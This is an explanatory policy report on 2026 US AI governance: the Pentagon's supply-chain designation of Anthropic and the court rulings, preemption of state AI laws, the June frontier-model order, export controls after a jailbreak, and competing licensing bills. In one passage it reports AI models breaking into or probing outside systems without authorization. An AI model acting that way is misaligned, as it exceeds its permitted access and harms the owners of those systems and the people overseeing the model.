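In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over terms that restricted the government's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, reports that he made his demand to Anthropic on February 24 and that the company refused on February 26.

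The government then went well beyond ending a contract. Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The government argued that officials, acting within the law, should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation. Judges took the second concern seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants". The argument is strongest for the Pentagon's own systems, including those that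 contractors run for it, and gives little support to a ban on business unrelated to the military.

CDT's chief executive, Givens, signed a letter to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees on March 5, alongside retired officers, a former CIA director and advocates from left and right. Jain did not sign it. In the letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces, the signatories argued that supply chain designations exist to keep out foreign adversaries, not to punish American companies for a disagreement. They also wanted Congress to settle the rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to a contract dispute.

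He was, however, one of seven lawyers named on the brief that CDT and the ACLU filed on March 16. The two groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend the designation, arguing that the government was punishing Anthropic for protected speech. Anthropic was one of CDT's smaller corporate donors in 2024, but they certified that no party to the case had helped write or pay for the brief.

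Most of the brief explains why "any lawful use" is a weak limit. The Pentagon considers it lawful to buy Americans' location data, so a contract with that phrase would let it analyze the data with AI. Officials also interpret surveillance law in secret. For years, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every domestic phone call under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government's theory was that a few of them might prove useful later. People who suspect that an agency has spied on them often can't prove it, so they can't get a court to rule on the practice.

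In the ACLU press release, Jain said that adding AI to brokered data would greatly expand the Pentagon's surveillance powers, and that "companies like Anthropic are well within their rights to push back". He spoke only about surveillance, and the brief is not evidence of his opinion on autonomous weapons because it expressly left them aside.

A company's contract terms are also a weak protection. The Pentagon can buy from a supplier with looser terms, and the company decides how to interpret its own. ACLU and CDT cited reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the main foreign intelligence surveillance law, which can include Americans' messages. They acknowledged that this raised questions about the limits the company had set. They wanted legislation for that reason, and the ban on buying data would be a start.

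Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in March, but in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

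The final rulings matched the earlier ones. In August, Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down the designation before her and blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing.

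Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects to the majority's reading of the statute, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. It can also still buy Americans' location data and analyze it with another company's model, since neither court was asked to decide whether that is legal.

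## 2025 and 2026: state AI laws, federal bills and the review of frontier models

The Anthropic rulings concerned what the government buys. Most new rules on how AI companies treat everyone else are state laws, and since 2025 the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress have tried to override them. Jain's 2024 testimony left open how much state law he would give up in exchange for a federal privacy act. In 2025, CDT opposed giving up any state AI laws, at least until Congress had passed its own protections.

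### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A later Senate version tied the ban to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, so a state that kept its AI laws could have lost funding. CDT opposed every version, mainly because Congress had enacted no comprehensive protections to replace the state rules, according to its newsletter *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). CDT and more than 50 other groups also warned that the ban could stop states from applying civil rights laws to biased software. The newsletter quotes Null, not Jain.

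The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, a result that Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) treats as the background to what Trump did next. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted with the majority once he was going to lose. In early December, negotiators left a similar ban out of the annual defense bill. Four days later, on December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes several of its levers:

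- The Justice Department would sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would withhold some BEAD money from states whose AI laws it found burdensome.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The FTC would explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies to what AI models produce.

The last two are weak. The FCC regulates communications providers and has no authority over AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*. The FTC was supposed to target state laws that force models to alter truthful answers, but the same article says no such laws exist. The FTC published a proposal anyway in July 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) objected that it would have the agency judge which AI answers are accurate.

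Lawsuits have worked better. Hall, speaking for CDT, was right that the order could not cancel a state law, but *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes how quickly Colorado gave way after the Justice Department joined a case against its AI law. The state attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days later. Colorado legislators then advanced a bill to replace it with a narrower one. They had already postponed the law once, so the federal government may only have hastened its end.

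### The Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. The framework covered seven subjects, including child safety, but Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found it short on details. It did not meet CDT's 2025 objection, because its recommendations protect nobody until Congress acts on them.

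On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, the bill would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and enforce general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

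DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that uniformity was one of the sponsors' main arguments. The argument is stronger for rules on training than for most other AI rules, because a company can give users in Texas and California different privacy settings but usually trains one model for the whole country. If two states required incompatible training methods, the company could not obey both, and if one state were much stricter than the rest, its rule would in effect apply nationwide.

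More than 100 groups and state legislators answered in a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), that these conflicts have not happened. They wrote that few regulatory bills have passed and that the states deliberately made them consistent. They also objected that the draft would not require any company to make a product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. Their main complaint was that states cannot regulate what a model does without affecting how its developer trains it.

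One of their examples, an Arkansas law on driverless cars, is a good test of the distinction between regulating deployment and regulating development. The law requires such a car to be capable of obeying traffic laws, including at railroad crossings, before it may operate. One company might train the driving software and another use it to run taxis in Little Rock. If the taxis misjudge railroad crossings, the state can keep them off the road, which looks like regulation of deployment. But the taxi company can't fix the problem without the developer, who may have to retrain the model, and the developer could argue that Arkansas is regulating development through the taxi company.

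That argument would probably fail, because the draft would displace only laws that specifically regulate development, and the Arkansas law does not set rules for how models are trained. Still, the state might spend years in court proving this, and the signatories fear that the cost alone would deter attorneys general. Colorado's quick retreat suggests that the fear is reasonable.

Other laws clearly regulate development. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, and the draft would replace them with broadly similar federal duties. People in those states would lose little at first, but their legislatures could not respond for three years if the federal rules proved too weak. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but considers it harmful on balance because it preempts too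 much.

CDT did not sign the June letter, although it had signed similar ones against the 2025 moratorium. This is not evidence that it supports the draft. Its earlier position does not settle its view of the draft either, because it had objected to a ten-year ban that put nothing in place of the state laws, whereas the draft would last three years and create federal duties.

### How the June 2026 order works

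On June 2, two days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order on the most capable models. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the administration briefly considered a licensing system in response, then chose voluntary review.

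Trump's order covers models according to their ability to hack, whereas Biden's 2023 order covered them according to the computing power used to train them. The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, design the tests in consultation with the White House and others. A model with advanced enough abilities becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". These partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools. The public may wait longer for access.

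The tests are classified. In *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (Thompson, 2026), privacy lawyer Erin Prest wondered how much the government would tell companies about why it had or hadn't covered their models. The secrecy has a good justification, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. But a developer who thinks the government has misjudged its model will find it hard to challenge a result it can't see.

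The White House emphasized in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This disclaimer stops agencies from using the order to justify a licensing system, but they keep every power they have under other laws.

### Jain's response and the case against licensing

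Jain welcomed most of the order in an emailed statement. He said it took steps to address the threats that advanced models pose to companies and critical infrastructure, and called its testing and benchmarking programs "important to promote cybersecurity and address other risks". He also approved of its attempt to avoid the "deeply concerning implications of a mandatory licensing regime" for new models. But he warned that the administration should not use the order to "punish companies for political or other arbitrary reasons", and said CDT would closely monitor how the government carried it out.

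In the remarks that Thompson quotes, Jain does not explain why licensing would be so concerning, but his warning about punishment suggests part of the reason. An official who can delay a model can also demand something in return for approving it, and Jain had already signed a brief accusing the Pentagon of punishing Anthropic for its speech. NetChoice, the trade group that had opposed Biden's order, feared that a later administration would make the voluntary system compulsory. CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* raises a similar worry from the free-market right, about the government's growing role in choosing which companies become trusted partners.

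Others have made a free speech argument against licensing AI models, which Jain does not make in his quoted remarks. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. People use AI models to write and to look for information, so a license to release a model resembles a license to publish. CDT made a related argument in June 2025, when it and EFF filed a brief in a Florida case about a chatbot. They urged the court to consider users' right to receive what chatbots produce, and warned that ignoring it would invite government interference in how people seek and share information. In July 2026, EFF explicitly raised prior restraint, but in objecting to the FTC's accuracy proposal rather than to licensing. In August, CDT joined EFF and others in asking the government to drop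 "unbiased AI" terms from its draft contracts for language models, according to EPIC's *Government AI Use*.

The speech argument is strong when officials judge a model's opinions but much weaker when they test whether it can break into a hospital's network. A license based only on such tests would restrict a dangerous ability regardless of the views the model expresses. But refusing the license would also block all the model's harmless uses, and officials who dislike a company could still be slow to approve its models. Developers of open models would have further difficulty because they can't promise to control later uses. That lack of control also strengthens the case for testing, since nobody can recall an open model after its release.

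Jain was much less specific about the dangers that might justify compulsory controls. "Other risks" could include biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems, but he named neither. The harms he described in his 2023 and 2024 testimony were mainly leaks, discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. CDT had at least mentioned chemical and biological weapons in its 2025 comments to the White House. In January 2026, CDT also published a paper on how the pressure to earn revenue affects privacy and product design at the most advanced AI companies, according to its newsletter *The India AI Impact Summit, New AI Developments, and More* (2026).

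### The case that voluntary review is too weak

A developer may decline a voluntary review when it matters most, because a company that expects bad results has more reason to refuse. If a test might delay a valuable product by two months, the developer bears the loss from the delay, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Jain's 2023 case for liability addressed this problem, but lawsuits are a poor remedy for catastrophes because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

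Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing a compulsory alternative. Independent bodies would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and autonomous self-improvement, and governments could block high-risk releases. His support is significant because Anthropic would have to comply, although a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor.

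Events over the summer made the argument more urgent. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without authorization, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. They asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and wanted states to keep the power to set stricter rules.

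A review before public release, whether voluntary or compulsory, would not have prevented all of these incidents, because some occurred while companies were testing their models. Jain objected to licenses "for release of new models", so he could consistently oppose those and support compulsory safeguards during development. He did not address that possibility in his remarks on the order.

### Export controls without a licensing law

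On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amodei had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify it. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it removed public access everywhere. On June 26, the department let about 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30 but reserved the right to reconsider. At the White House's request, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved organizations.

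The administration had a safety reason for acting, and nothing published proves that it was punishing Anthropic. But according to Lau and colleagues, White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of the company's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that the administration's actions amounted to a licensing system, despite the disclaimer in the June order.

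After the export controls, Jain's warning about arbitrary treatment looks well founded, but his objection to licensing looks weaker because the government could stop a release without a licensing law. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and no deadline for a decision. A statute could set both and add a right of appeal, which might protect a developer better than the voluntary system Jain preferred. It would also make the government's power permanent and probably lead officials to use it more often. Jain's quoted remarks concern only the order, so they do not show how he would weigh this tradeoff after the export controls.

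### The September accord and the bills of December

In September, senators considered writing such a statute. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a bill on catastrophic risks. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent such risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also have overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

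That same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord went further than the June order, which dealt mainly with cybersecurity before release, but it gave the government no new legal power to act against a company that broke its promises. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

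By early December, the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and three bills in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three, which differ from the earlier proposals mainly in leaving stronger state laws alone:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power to stop a release | State laws |
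|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Independent auditors | No | Bars laws on development for three years |
| Senate proposal (September) | Undecided | Yes, with court review | Overrides them |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Yes | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes, and every covered model needs approval | Stronger laws survive |
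| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Stronger laws survive |

Jain's objection to licensing applies most directly to the MONITOR Act. Under that act, if officials took six months to decide about a model, the developer would have to wait. Under a law that only let officials block a model, the developer could release it unless they acted. Such a law would give officials less opportunity to punish a company by doing nothing, but it would also allow a dangerous model to be released if they were slow. It is unclear from Jain's June statement whether he would accept a law of this kind.

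Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft that included a ban on state rules, now sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which has neither that ban nor binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would set binding standards and let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce all three bills in the new Congress.
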